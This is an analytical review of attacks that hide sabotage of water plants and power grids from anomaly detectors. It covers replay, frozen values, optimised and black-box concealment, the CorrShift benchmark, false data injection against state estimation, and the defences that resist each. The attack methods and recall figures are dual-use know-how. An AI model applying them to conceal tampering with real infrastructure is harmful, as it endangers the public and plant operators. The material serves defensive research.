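*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) treats the integrity of the data and the detector's resistance to evasion as separate requirements, and notes that a compromised sensor can sign malicious data. It proposes deriving the sensor's key from tiny physical variations in its chip. That would make the sensor hard to impersonate, but it would not help with the warm probe, because the genuine sensor would still sign the 35 °C reading.

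Accurate, verified data can still come from a process under attack. When the intruder opens the drain and the level reaches only 1.10 m, the sensor reports and signs 1.10 m. The reading is authentic, intact, fresh, complete and true, yet it records the effect of an attack. Treating its valid signature as a sign of safety would mean disregarding evidence that a detector needs.

Gollmann and Krotofil (2016) conclude that protecting the computers and networks is not enough to protect a cyber-physical system. In their view, the system should also check the veracity of its inputs, and its control algorithms should be able to withstand some hostile interference.

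### A correct test on unverified measurements

The two tasks are easiest to confuse when a system comes with a mathematical proof. When a utility reports that its detector raised no alarm, the regulator can't confirm this without examining the plant's data, which the utility may want to keep confidential. *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) lets the utility supply a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that shows a computation is correct without revealing the confidential values in it.

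The detector in zkSTAR is an extended Kalman filter, a model that keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and uses it to forecast the next sensor values. The program adds up the residuals (the differences between measured and forecast values) over a time window, scales the totals by their expected variation, squares them and adds the squares. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a fixed threshold.

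The proofs cover this calculation and its continuity over time. The utility has to commit to its model in advance. It also publishes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the state estimate at the start and end of each time period. Each period's starting hash has to match the previous period's ending hash, so the regulator would notice if the utility skipped a period or went back to an old state.

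Ramanan and colleagues tested the system on two recorded datasets, HAI from industrial control and ORNL-PS from a power system. The version with proofs raised its alarms during the attack periods, much as an ordinary version did. Generating a proof took about 50 to 80 seconds on average, and checking it almost always took less than 1.5 seconds. Utilities would generate proofs only when a regulator asked for them.

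The main theorem concerns the suppression of alarms. During an attack, the probability that a utility can present a valid proof and still report no alarm is at most

ε_max + α + a negligible term

The negligible term covers the chance of breaking the cryptography, and α is the false-alarm rate of the statistical test. Only the remaining term, ε_max, accounts for whether the measurements are true. It is the largest probability that the *reported* measurements pass the test when the *real* ones would have failed it.

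Ramanan and colleagues assume that ε_max is much smaller than α and leave bounding it to future work. They also assume that the attacker manipulates data at a single point, and they exclude gradual attacks that need weeks or months of control over the equipment. A small ε_max is plausible for rounding and calibration errors, but not for a concealment attack, in which the attacker chooses reported values that pass in place of real ones that would fail. If the attacker can always find such values, ε_max is 1. The theorem's upper bound on the probability is then above 1, so it is uninformative.

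In the tank example, the true level is 1.10 m and the utility's program receives 1.20 m. The residual is zero, so the program correctly reports no alarm, and the proof is valid. The proof shows that the program applied the agreed test to the figures it received, but not that those figures came from the sensor or match the actual water level.

Such a proof is still useful against some intrusions, because someone who broke into the detector's machine to raise the alarm threshold or delete an alarm could no longer produce a valid one. If the sensor signed its readings and the proof included a check of the signatures, the proof could also guarantee the readings' authenticity and integrity, though readings from the warm thermometer would still pass.

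### Is a consistency check a form of verification?

Detectors arguably already verify data, since a process-based detector compares readings with one another. If the flows imply a water level of 1.20 m and the reported level is 1.10 m, either a reading is false or water is escaping. Krotofil lists plausibility and consistency checks among the ways to achieve veracity, along with tamper-resistant sensors and the filtering of suspicious input signals. She also proposes a method of this kind for locating falsified sensor signals.

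The same calculation can both detect an attack and verify the data, but a consistency check tests a reading only against other readings and a model of the process. If the check fails, the fault may lie in the data, the model or the tank. A real drain and a faked one, for example, raise identical alarms. If the check passes, the readings may still be false, because an attacker can change several of them together so that they agree.

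The strength of the evidence from a passed check therefore depends on where the compared values come from. If the level and both flows reach the detector through one compromised controller, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Agreement with a separately wired gauge is stronger evidence, unless the attacker has compromised that gauge too.

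## How can false sensor readings hide an attack from a learned detector?

A process-based detector flags a false reading only if the reading breaks a pattern that the detector learned from past data. Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, examined which patterns existing detectors check. They distinguish three kinds of consistency in plant data:

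- **Spatial consistency** is agreement between different sensors at the same moment. If a pump is running, the flow meter behind it should show a flow.
- **Temporal consistency** is a plausible course over time. The level in a large tank can't jump from 1.00 m to 1.60 m in a second.
- **Statistical consistency** means that a signal keeps its usual mean and variance. A level reading whose last digit normally flickers shouldn't stay at exactly 1.20 m for an hour.

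### Replaying, shuffling and freezing

Erba and Tippenhauer designed one concealment attack to break each consistency. If the attack succeeds, the detector doesn't check that consistency reliably.

One test of spatial consistency replays old recordings for some sensors while the others report true values. Each replayed signal is plausible by itself but no longer matches those of neighbouring sensors. A test of temporal consistency replays recordings for all the sensors but shuffles the order of the recorded moments. The values within each moment still match one another, and the mean and variance stay normal, but no real process would produce the values in that order.

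To test statistical consistency, they freeze every sensor at its last value from before the attack, so the variance drops to zero. They call this stale data. Industrial devices commonly treat the last value they received as current, so an attacker can cause stale data by blocking new data, without forging any values.

In the tank example, suppose an intruder has disabled the overflow protection and wants to hide the rising water level. At ten o'clock the level is 1.00 m, the inflow is 1.2 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 0.8. The intruder freezes the reported level at 1.00 m but can't change the flow readings. At eleven the detector forecasts 1.20 m from the flows but receives 1.00 m. The residual of 0.20 m is four times the alarm threshold of 0.05 m, so the detector raises an alarm because the frozen level doesn't match the true flow readings.

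A detector that received only the level readings would probably raise no alarm. It forecasts each reading from earlier ones, so after a run of identical values it would naturally forecast the same value again, and the false reading would match it.

An attacker who also freezes the flow readings can defeat some detectors that compare sensors. The values 1.00, 1.2 and 0.8 came from normal operation, so an autoencoder that receives readings from one moment at a time keeps reconstructing them closely until the tank overflows. A detector that had learned the balance equation would still raise an alarm, because the level can't stay constant for an hour while more water enters than leaves.

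### Results for six detectors

Erba and Tippenhauer ran these attacks against six published detectors, using data from BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network with 43 signals. Erba's dissertation gives the recall in each case.

| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Frozen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR (forecasts one sensor) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| PASAD (one sensor) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
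| SFIG (if-then rules) | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The AR (autoregressive) detector forecasts a pressure reading from the previous 20 and accumulates the residuals with CUSUM. Shuffled readings change abruptly and produce large residuals, so the detector maintained its recall. When the readings were frozen, its recall fell to 0 because they were perfectly predictable.

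PASAD had the opposite weakness. It measures how far a stretch of recent readings lies from the centre of the cluster that normal stretches form. Shuffled normal readings stay near that centre, but a frozen value often lies well away from it, so freezing made the attack easier to detect and nearly doubled PASAD's recall. An attacker who happened to freeze the signal near its usual mean would be harder to detect.

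SFIG checks rules mined from normal data. Many of these rules apply only when something changes, such as a pump switching on, so they never apply to frozen data. The fully connected autoencoder receives readings from one moment at a time, so the order of moments can't affect its output. The other two autoencoders receive readings from pairs of successive moments, but only the LSTM version kept part of its recall when the order was wrong.

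The effect of replaying only some sensors depended on the detector. SFIG's recall dropped to about 0.01 when the attacker controlled 4 of the 43 signals. The autoencoders kept about 40% of their original recall even when the attacker replayed 40 of the 43. The test did not apply to AR and PASAD, because each received a single pressure signal.

No detector passed every test that applied to it, even though the standard for passing was lenient. Erba and Tippenhauer count SFIG and the LSTM autoencoder as detecting shuffled replay, although shuffled replay cut their recall by about two thirds and two fifths, respectively. However, AR and PASAD missed roughly three quarters of the attack samples even without concealment, so a drop to a recall of 0 is small for them. A preprint of the study, *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), tested four detectors and found that removing the temporal and spatial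 features from a detector's model made it vulnerable.

These weaknesses had gone unnoticed partly because the three most widely used water datasets contained neither data frozen on its way to the detector nor shuffled replay, so a detector could score well on them without being tested on either. Erba and Tippenhauer then built a combined detector that checks all three consistencies.

### Changing as little as possible

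Replay and freezing ignore what the plant is doing at the time. A more careful attacker starts from the true readings and changes them just enough to bring the detector's error below its threshold. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, treated this as a constrained optimisation problem. The paper's results are now the historical baseline for the field. The attacker wants to

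minimise (1/n) × Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

where xᵢ is the true reading of sensor i, δᵢ is the change the attacker makes to it, and x̂ᵢ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The sum is the mean squared error that the detector itself uses. The constraints are that δᵢ can differ from zero for at most k of the n sensors, that the error must end up below the alarm threshold, and that the attacker must finish the calculation before the next reading is due.

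In the leaking tank example from the first section, the detector received (1.00, 1.10, 1.2, 0.8), and its mean squared error was 0.00145, above the threshold of 0.0009. Most of the error came from the level at eleven o'clock, 1.10 m. Suppose the attacker can change only that number, so k is 1, and reports 1.16 m. If the network now outputs (0.99, 1.19, 1.19, 0.80), the differences are 0.01, −0.03, 0.01 and 0, and the error is 0.000275, so the alarm stays off. The attacker didn't need to report 1.20 m, the value an intact tank would have had, because any value that brought the error under 0.0009 would have kept the alarm off.

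Erba and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker, who knows the detector's model, parameters and threshold, repeatedly picks the reading with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range and keeps any that reduce the error. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector works by reconstruction. This attacker records normal traffic, trains another autoencoder on it, and uses that network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The attack works without feedback from the detector because both networks have learned how the same plant normally behaves.

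The table gives the detector's recall for several values of k. WADI is a physical water distribution testbed with 82 signals in this experiment. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

| Signals changed | Partial or full replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 40 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
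| BATADAL, 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

An attacker who controls every signal does not need to optimise the false readings, because replaying normal readings on all of them works as well or better. Replaying only some signals can make the attack easier to detect. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL signals, the detector's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94 because the replayed signals contradicted the rest.

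Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the signals. This threshold is approximate and fits BATADAL better than WADI. On BATADAL, replay still worked at 93% and failed at 81%. The choice of signals matters as well as their number. On WADI, replaying only two to four well-chosen signals lowered recall to between 0.40 and 0.49. On BATADAL, replaying the signals of a single controller lowered recall to 0.36, perhaps because those signals agree with one another and have few links to the rest.

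The paper's best-known result is that the detector's recall on WADI fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when an attacker manipulated 4 of 82 signals. That attacker had white-box access and could also choose the four most useful signals. A black-box attacker lowered recall to 0.27 with four signals. When the attacker could instead change only the signals handled by one WADI controller, recall was 0.12 for the white-box attacker and 0.36 for a black-box attacker who could still read the rest of the traffic. Recall was 0.45 when the black-box attacker could neither read nor change anything outside that controller.

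Using only 16 hours of normal WADI traffic, 5% of what was available, the black-box attacker reduced the detector's recall to 0.24 when it could change every signal.

The attack also transferred to other architectures when Erba and colleagues sent the same falsified BATADAL readings to an LSTM detector and a convolutional one. With all 43 signals changed, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one. With 10 signals changed, recall fell to 0.29 and 0.38 respectively. Replacing one neural network with another would therefore have been a weak defence.

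The researchers then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed, where it received 62 signals every 10 seconds. They manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when either method was used to hide them with false readings. The black-box method computed each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to keep pace with a real plant. However, the researchers simulated the substitution of the values and assumed the attacker controlled all the signals, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could gain that control.

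### Detectors that forecast

An attacker trying to fool a forecasting detector must account for how each false reading changes later forecasts, because the detector uses past readings as input. If the attacker raises the reported level at eleven, the forecast for noon changes, and the false reading for noon must match the new forecast.

In 2020, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, found two ways to hide an attack from a detector that raises an alarm when sensor readings differ too much from its forecasts. In the simpler one, the attacker runs a copy of the detector and reports the copy's forecasts as sensor readings. If the detector forecasts 1.20 m, the attacker reports 1.20 m, and the residual for that sensor, the difference between forecast and reading, is zero. This does not stop other sensors from raising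 alarms. The second method optimises the false readings over the whole attack so that every sensor's accumulated residual stays below its threshold. For this, the attacker needs good models of both the plant and the detector.

Zizzo and colleagues used recordings from the SWaT testbed and their own LSTM detector. The first version of the detector received 12 continuous signals, such as levels and flows, and caught 24 of 34 attacks. They hid 23 of those 24 by falsifying an average of 2.87 signals. The second version also received the on/off states of pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, and caught 29 attacks. They hid 27 of those by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals. Replay needed an average of 10.26 signals against the second version. Against the first, it worked for only two attacks, because the detector compared the replayed levels and flows with the true pump states.

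Hiding attacks that set off alarms on six or more sensors required 5.63 falsified signals on average, compared with 1.4 for attacks that affected fewer sensors. In one case, an attempt to run a tank too low raised alarms on four sensors, and the researchers silenced all four by falsifying a single level reading. The detector used that reading to forecast the other three, so changing it moved those forecasts closer to the true readings.

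*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an indirect attack on detectors that represent a plant as a graph of linked sensors. Within a fixed budget, the attacker alters the readings of sensors that influence the forecast for a target sensor, but leaves the target's own readings unchanged.

### Detectors that are not neural networks

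Neural networks may seem especially easy to deceive with false sensor readings because they compute smooth functions, so an attacker can work out which small change to the input reduces the error fastest. A set of if-then rules has no such gradient, since each rule either holds or doesn't.

*White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023) showed that checking readings against rules gives little protection. For a rule such as "if the valve is open, the level is below 4", the attack finds the part that the current readings violate and tries to reduce the distance to the nearest permitted value. The attacker can change only the newest reading, because a real attacker can't revise values that the detector has already received.

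They attacked five detectors on SWaT data: AR, PASAD, SFIG, a linear model (LTI) that forecasts three tank levels from 22 other signals, and a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around normal data. The replay column gives the results Erba reports from the same tests.

| Detector | Recall without concealment | Replay | White-box | Signals the white-box attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
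| AR | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1 of 1 |
| LTI | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 3 of 25 |
| SVM | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| PASAD | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 of 1 |
| SFIG | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 3 of 51 |

Replay nearly matched the white-box attack in every row, so knowing the detector hardly improved concealment, but it did let the attacker change fewer signals. Against SFIG, replay changed about 28 signals on average and the white-box attack fewer than 3, while against the linear model they changed about 21 and 3. For the remaining three detectors, the results in the last column are less impressive than they may appear, because the attacker controlled everything the detector received.

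The computation averaged about a third of a second in the slowest case, which was again fast enough for SWaT's one reading a second. However, the cruder attacks did not carry over reliably from one plant to another. Freezing reduced the AR detector's recall to 0 on BATADAL but only to 0.20 on SWaT, and shuffled replay raised the linear model's recall from 0.69 to almost 1. An attacker who didn't know the detector could easily pick the wrong attack.

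### Fourteen detectors in 2026

The older studies are hard to compare because each used its own detectors, data and assumptions. In *FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark presented in June 2026, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues attacked 14 detectors under one set of rules. The attacker doesn't know the type of model or how it prepares its data, but can submit readings and learn whether they raise an alarm.

The false readings also have to be plausible. The attacker can't alter the on/off states of actuators, and every sensor value has to stay within its valid range. The change made to a sensor's readings has to vary smoothly over time, because a thermometer that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees in one step would be noticed even without a learned detector. A reading that falls into several overlapping windows must have the same false value in each. Some earlier attacks didn't follow this last rule and could give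 the eleven o'clock level different values in consecutive windows, which can't happen in a real data stream.

The benchmark's main attack, CorrShift, takes a batch of consecutive readings, one minute long for SWaT, and shifts each sensor's readings by a constant 1% of its range. If a tank's level ranges over 1 m, the shift is 1 cm. The attack shifts sensors that normally rise together in the same direction, and sensors that normally move oppositely in opposite directions. It tries each sensor in turn as the lead, submits the result to the detector, and keeps the version that causes the most detection errors.

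| Detector | Data | Recall before | Recall under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SVM | SWaT | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| One-class SVM | SWaT | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Feedforward network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
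| LSTM autoencoder | SWaT | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deep network with LSTM layers | SWaT | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Recall fell to zero or 0.0001 for 10 of the 14 detectors. The type of model made little difference, as tree-based classifiers, neural networks and a simple probabilistic classifier all failed. One of the two detectors that had undergone adversarial training (training on deliberately altered examples) also failed.

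The other four detectors didn't really withstand the attack either. Ghosh and colleagues say the SVM retained some robustness, but its accuracy of 12% equals the share of attack samples in the data because it flagged every sample. The network with the smoothing filter did best. Its recall rose, but its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.27, which implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.5% to about 37%. The adversarially trained decision tree flagged roughly three quarters of normal samples, and the nearest-neighbours detector flagged almost all of them.

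CorrShift is designed to cause these false alarms in normal operation, so that operators stop paying attention, and to suppress alarms during an attack. An accuracy of 0 means the detector missed every attack sample and flagged every normal one. The program uses the dataset's true labels to push each verdict the wrong way. This is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because intruders know when their own attack is running.

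Other features of the benchmark favour the attacker. CorrShift shifts every sensor it is allowed to change, whereas Zizzo and colleagues needed to change only about three. Its plausibility rules rely on valid ranges and statistical correlations, not on a model of the plant. In the tank, adding 1 cm to every level reading leaves the hourly rise at 0.20 m, but a simultaneous shift in the inflow reading implies a slightly different rise. A check based on the balance equation might or might not catch this small discrepancy.

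Ghosh and colleagues also tried attacks that need fewer queries. They trained a substitute for the target detector, computed false readings against the substitute and sent those to the target. For most detectors, this worked less well than CorrShift. False readings that CorrShift computed against one detector often fooled another. In one pairing 90% of them succeeded and in another 96%, but only 12% did in a third, between a decision tree that used windows and a convolutional network that judged single moments. However, 12% is also the share of attack samples in SWaT, so the network could have missed every attack and judged all the normal samples correctly, which would be a complete success for an intruder who wanted only concealment.

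### Could an attacker get this much access?

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that the attacks of both Erba and Zizzo require an adversary who can rewrite the process values that field devices report. An engineer might object that an intruder who can rewrite dozens of readings as they arrive, copy the detector and test it at leisure has already taken over the plant. But the attacks differ a good deal in what they require beyond the ability to rewrite readings.

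The reply is strongest against attacks that query the detector. CorrShift needs the detector's verdict on each sensor the attacker can change, in every batch, and in a live plant a failed trial raises an alarm. For this reason, Erba and colleagues did not allow their black-box attacker to query the detector. Ghosh and colleagues accept the limitation and call for research on attacks that need neither queries nor a substitute model. An intruder with a stolen copy of the detector could run the trials elsewhere, but would no longer be a black-box attacker in any useful sense.

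Erba also considers detailed knowledge of a complex process difficult, if not impossible, for many attackers to obtain. Zizzo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the detector's design and training data but not its exact parameters. They trained a second detector in the same way and sent it the false readings they had computed for the first. Of the 23 successful attacks on continuous signals, 18 still worked, but only 15 of the 27 on mixed signals did. Errors in the attacker's model of the plant can also make the attack detectable. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), the attacker used an imperfect model of a simulated plant to cancel the attack's visible effects, and PASAD's score crossed its threshold soon after the attack started.

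Neither point applies to replay, frozen values or the black-box autoencoder, which need no queries and no knowledge of the detector's parameters. In many of the tests above, they reduced recall to 0 or close to it. The attacker must control the data, but this can be easier than the number of sensors suggests. Compromising 43 sensors across a city one by one is hard, but all 43 values pass through the link to the historian and through the detector's own machine. At either point, a full replay is the simplest attack and among the most effective. Optimisation matters mainly to an intruder who controls one controller or one remote station.

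A tighter restriction is that the attacker needs to send false values to the detector while the controller acts on true ones. Zizzo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Kravchik and Shabtai in which the same false readings had to deceive the detector and make the controller do the intended damage. Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. FEVA-ICS places its attacker between the sensors and the controllers, so the detector and the controllers both receive the false values. However, it used recorded data, in which no controller responds to the shifted readings.

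## Which false readings can no consistency check expose?

Most of the concealment attacks on water plants exploited relationships that the detectors had failed to learn. But even a detector that had learned every relationship between the readings would accept false readings that describe a possible state of the process. This is clearest in power grids, where simple equations link the readings.

### Estimating the state of a grid

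A power grid's control centre receives readings from meters on lines and in substations. Every meter is slightly inaccurate, and some fail. The centre therefore uses all the readings together to estimate the state of the grid, a shorter list of numbers that determines every power flow. Operators use this estimate to decide, for example, how much each generator should produce and to judge whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line.

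Engineers often use a simplification called the DC model, which considers only real power and treats the equations as linear. In this model, the readings depend on the state as follows:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n state variables, and e is the list of meter errors. The state variables are the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus, and power flows from a bus that is ahead to one that is behind. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine the matrix H.

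A grid usually has many more meters than state variables. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings z, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then subtracts the values that this estimate implies, Hx̂, from the readings. If the length of this residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre's program reports bad data. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, engineers can calculate the τ that gives a chosen false-alarm rate.

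### Three buses and two false flows

Suppose three lines, each with a reactance of 1, join three buses in a triangle. Reactance determines how large an angle difference a given flow needs, and at a value of 1 the flow simply equals the difference:

P12 = θ1 − θ2, P13 = θ1 − θ3, P23 = θ2 − θ3

Bus 1 is the reference, so θ1 is 0 and the state consists of θ2 and θ3. Adding the equations for P12 and P23 gives P12 + P23 = P13 for any angles. The true flows, as fractions of a chosen base power, are P12 = 0.1, P13 = 0.2 and P23 = 0.1.

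| Readings | P12 | P13 | P23 | P12 + P23 − P13 | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| P13 false | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.058 |
| P13 and P23 false | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.01, a threshold of 0.026 gives a false alarm in 1% of tests. Changing P13 alone to 0.3 produces a residual of 0.058, so the test catches it. Changing P23 to 0.2 as well brings the residual back to zero, but the readings now imply that customers at bus 3 draw 0.5 instead of 0.3. An operator might act to relieve a nonexistent overload on the line from bus 1 to bus 3.

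Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the general form of such errors. An attacker picks any list c of changes to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the example, c lowers θ3 by 0.1 and leaves θ2 alone, so a adds 0 to P12, 0.1 to P13 and 0.1 to P23. Engineers already had methods for finding several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that those methods relied on the same residual and therefore failed too.

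Their result applies to readings taken at one moment. A detector that follows the grid over time might flag a jump in the load at bus 3 from 0.3 to 0.5 within seconds. But an attacker could introduce the change slowly or imitate a state the grid is often in. If the false readings occur with the same probabilities as normal ones, the total variation bound implies that a detector that receives only those readings can do no better than a random guess.

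### How many meters must an attacker control?

Liu and colleagues proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough for such an attack. In the example, 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so any two of the three meters are enough. A standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 readings and 299 state variables, so any 824 meters are enough.

An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because each angle affects only readings nearby. Liu and colleagues simulated five test grids with 9 to 300 buses, and in each, four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some undetectable error. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid.

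Changing a particular angle is harder. On the 300-bus grid, an attacker had to compromise up to 27 meters to do so, or up to nearly 40 to leave every other angle unchanged. Falsifying ten chosen angles required between 55 and 140 meters.

These figures come from simulations with the DC model and an attacker who knew H exactly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that power companies usually keep their grid configurations secret and that meter data is difficult to alter, but they consider it careless to assume that nobody could learn the configuration or alter the data.

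### Which readings to verify

Suppose the operator can verify P12 and P13, perhaps with separately wired meters, so that any falsification of them is noticed. An undetectable attack must then leave both at their true values. Since P12 depends only on θ2 and P13 only on θ3, an attack cannot shift either angle in the estimate without changing a verified reading. The list c must therefore be zero, which leaves no undetectable error. If someone falsifies P23 alone, the readings no longer satisfy P12 + P23 = P13, and the consistency check detects the change.

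Verifying any two of the three flows would work equally well, but verifying only one is not enough. The attack in the table did not alter P12, so verifying P12 alone would not have stopped it.

In a larger grid, let H_P contain the rows of H that belong to the verified readings. An undetectable attack has to satisfy H_P c = 0 for some c other than zero. No such c exists exactly when

rank(H_P) = n

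The rank is the number of independent rows, so the operator has to verify at least n independent readings, where n is the number of state variables. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, likewise found that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. For the 300-bus grid, the operator has to verify at least 299 of the 1,122 readings.

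Independence matters because a second meter on the same line adds nothing to the rank, and neither does a third verified flow in the triangle, because the other two determine it. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) analyses the problem using the network's graph. If an operator verifies only line flows, the verified lines must connect all the buses. The smallest such set has no loops and is called a spanning tree.

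An operator who can't afford n verified readings may still protect the state variables that matter most. According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013), no undetectable attack can alter a chosen set D of state variables if and only if

rank(H_P) = rank(H_P without the columns for D) + |D|

where |D| is the number of variables in D. Suppose D contains only θ3. Verifying P13 alone meets the condition, because P13 depends on θ3 and nothing else. Verifying P23 alone does not, because an attacker could shift θ2 and θ3 by the same amount and leave P23 unchanged. Even with P13 verified, θ2 remains open to attack. For example, P12 = 0.2 and P23 = 0 still add up to the true P13 of 0.2.

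All these conditions require the verified readings to be true, so a valid signature alone is not enough.

### Outvoting false sensors

A failed consistency check doesn't reveal which reading is false. In the example, the readings 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 would be consistent if just one of P12, P13 or P23 were really 0.2, so any one of the three meters could be the false one.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, determined when a defender can recover the true state anyway. They considered a system with p sensors, of which an attacker controls up to q and can make them report anything. The defender doesn't know which sensors are false, but the same ones stay false throughout. The state changes from one step to the next according to a matrix A, and the sensors depend on it through a matrix C. Recovery after T steps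 is possible if and only if, for every z other than zero,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between them. Any two states must therefore produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If only 2q or fewer differed, an attacker could falsify half of those sensors in one state, or the other half in the other state, and the defender would receive identical data either way.

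Three gauges on one tank all respond to any change in the level, so the condition is 3 > 2q and the defender can tolerate one false gauge (q = 1). With five gauges, the defender can tolerate two. The tolerable number of false sensors is always less than half the total, and it can be much lower. In the three-bus grid, some pairs of states differ in only two readings. The condition 2 > 2q then holds only for q = 0, so the defender can't correct even one false meter from a single set of readings.

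Observing a system for longer can help expose false readings. If one tank drains into another, a gauge on the lower tank at first gives no information about the level in the upper tank, but it does once water has flowed down. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for almost all linear systems with p sensors and n state variables, the number of sensors whose false readings can be corrected reaches its maximum, ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, after n time steps. Observing for more than n steps does not increase this number.

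"Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and a real plant with many unconnected parts can be an exception. Checking a particular system is also slow, because the straightforward method may have to examine 2^p combinations of sensors. The theorem assumes an exactly known linear model and noiseless readings. More fundamentally, an intruder on the link to the historian may control every reading at once, in which case a majority of uncompromised sensors does not help.

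### How much harm fits under the threshold?

Real detectors tolerate small residuals because of noise, so an attack can go undetected even if its error isn't exactly of the form Hc. Urbina and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. Recall against such an attacker is zero by definition, so it can't distinguish a good detector from a bad one. They instead proposed plotting the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause against the expected time between false alarms.

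If the tank's alarm threshold is 0.05 m, an attacker can report a level 0.05 m below every hourly forecast without triggering the alarm. Each forecast starts from the previous false level, so the errors add up to 0.30 m after six hours and 1.20 m after a day.

With CUSUM at the settings used earlier (b = 0.01 m, threshold 0.10 m), the attacker can report 0.11 m too little in the first hour without raising an alarm, but this uses up the whole allowance. After that, the error can grow by only 0.01 m an hour, reaching 0.16 m after six hours and 0.34 m after a day. CUSUM permits a larger error at the start but a much smaller one in the long run.

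Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in a real tank. Its controller closed the inlet at 0.8 m and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so an attacker needed to hide 0.3 m of water. When the detector tested each residual separately, undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented the overflow with a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

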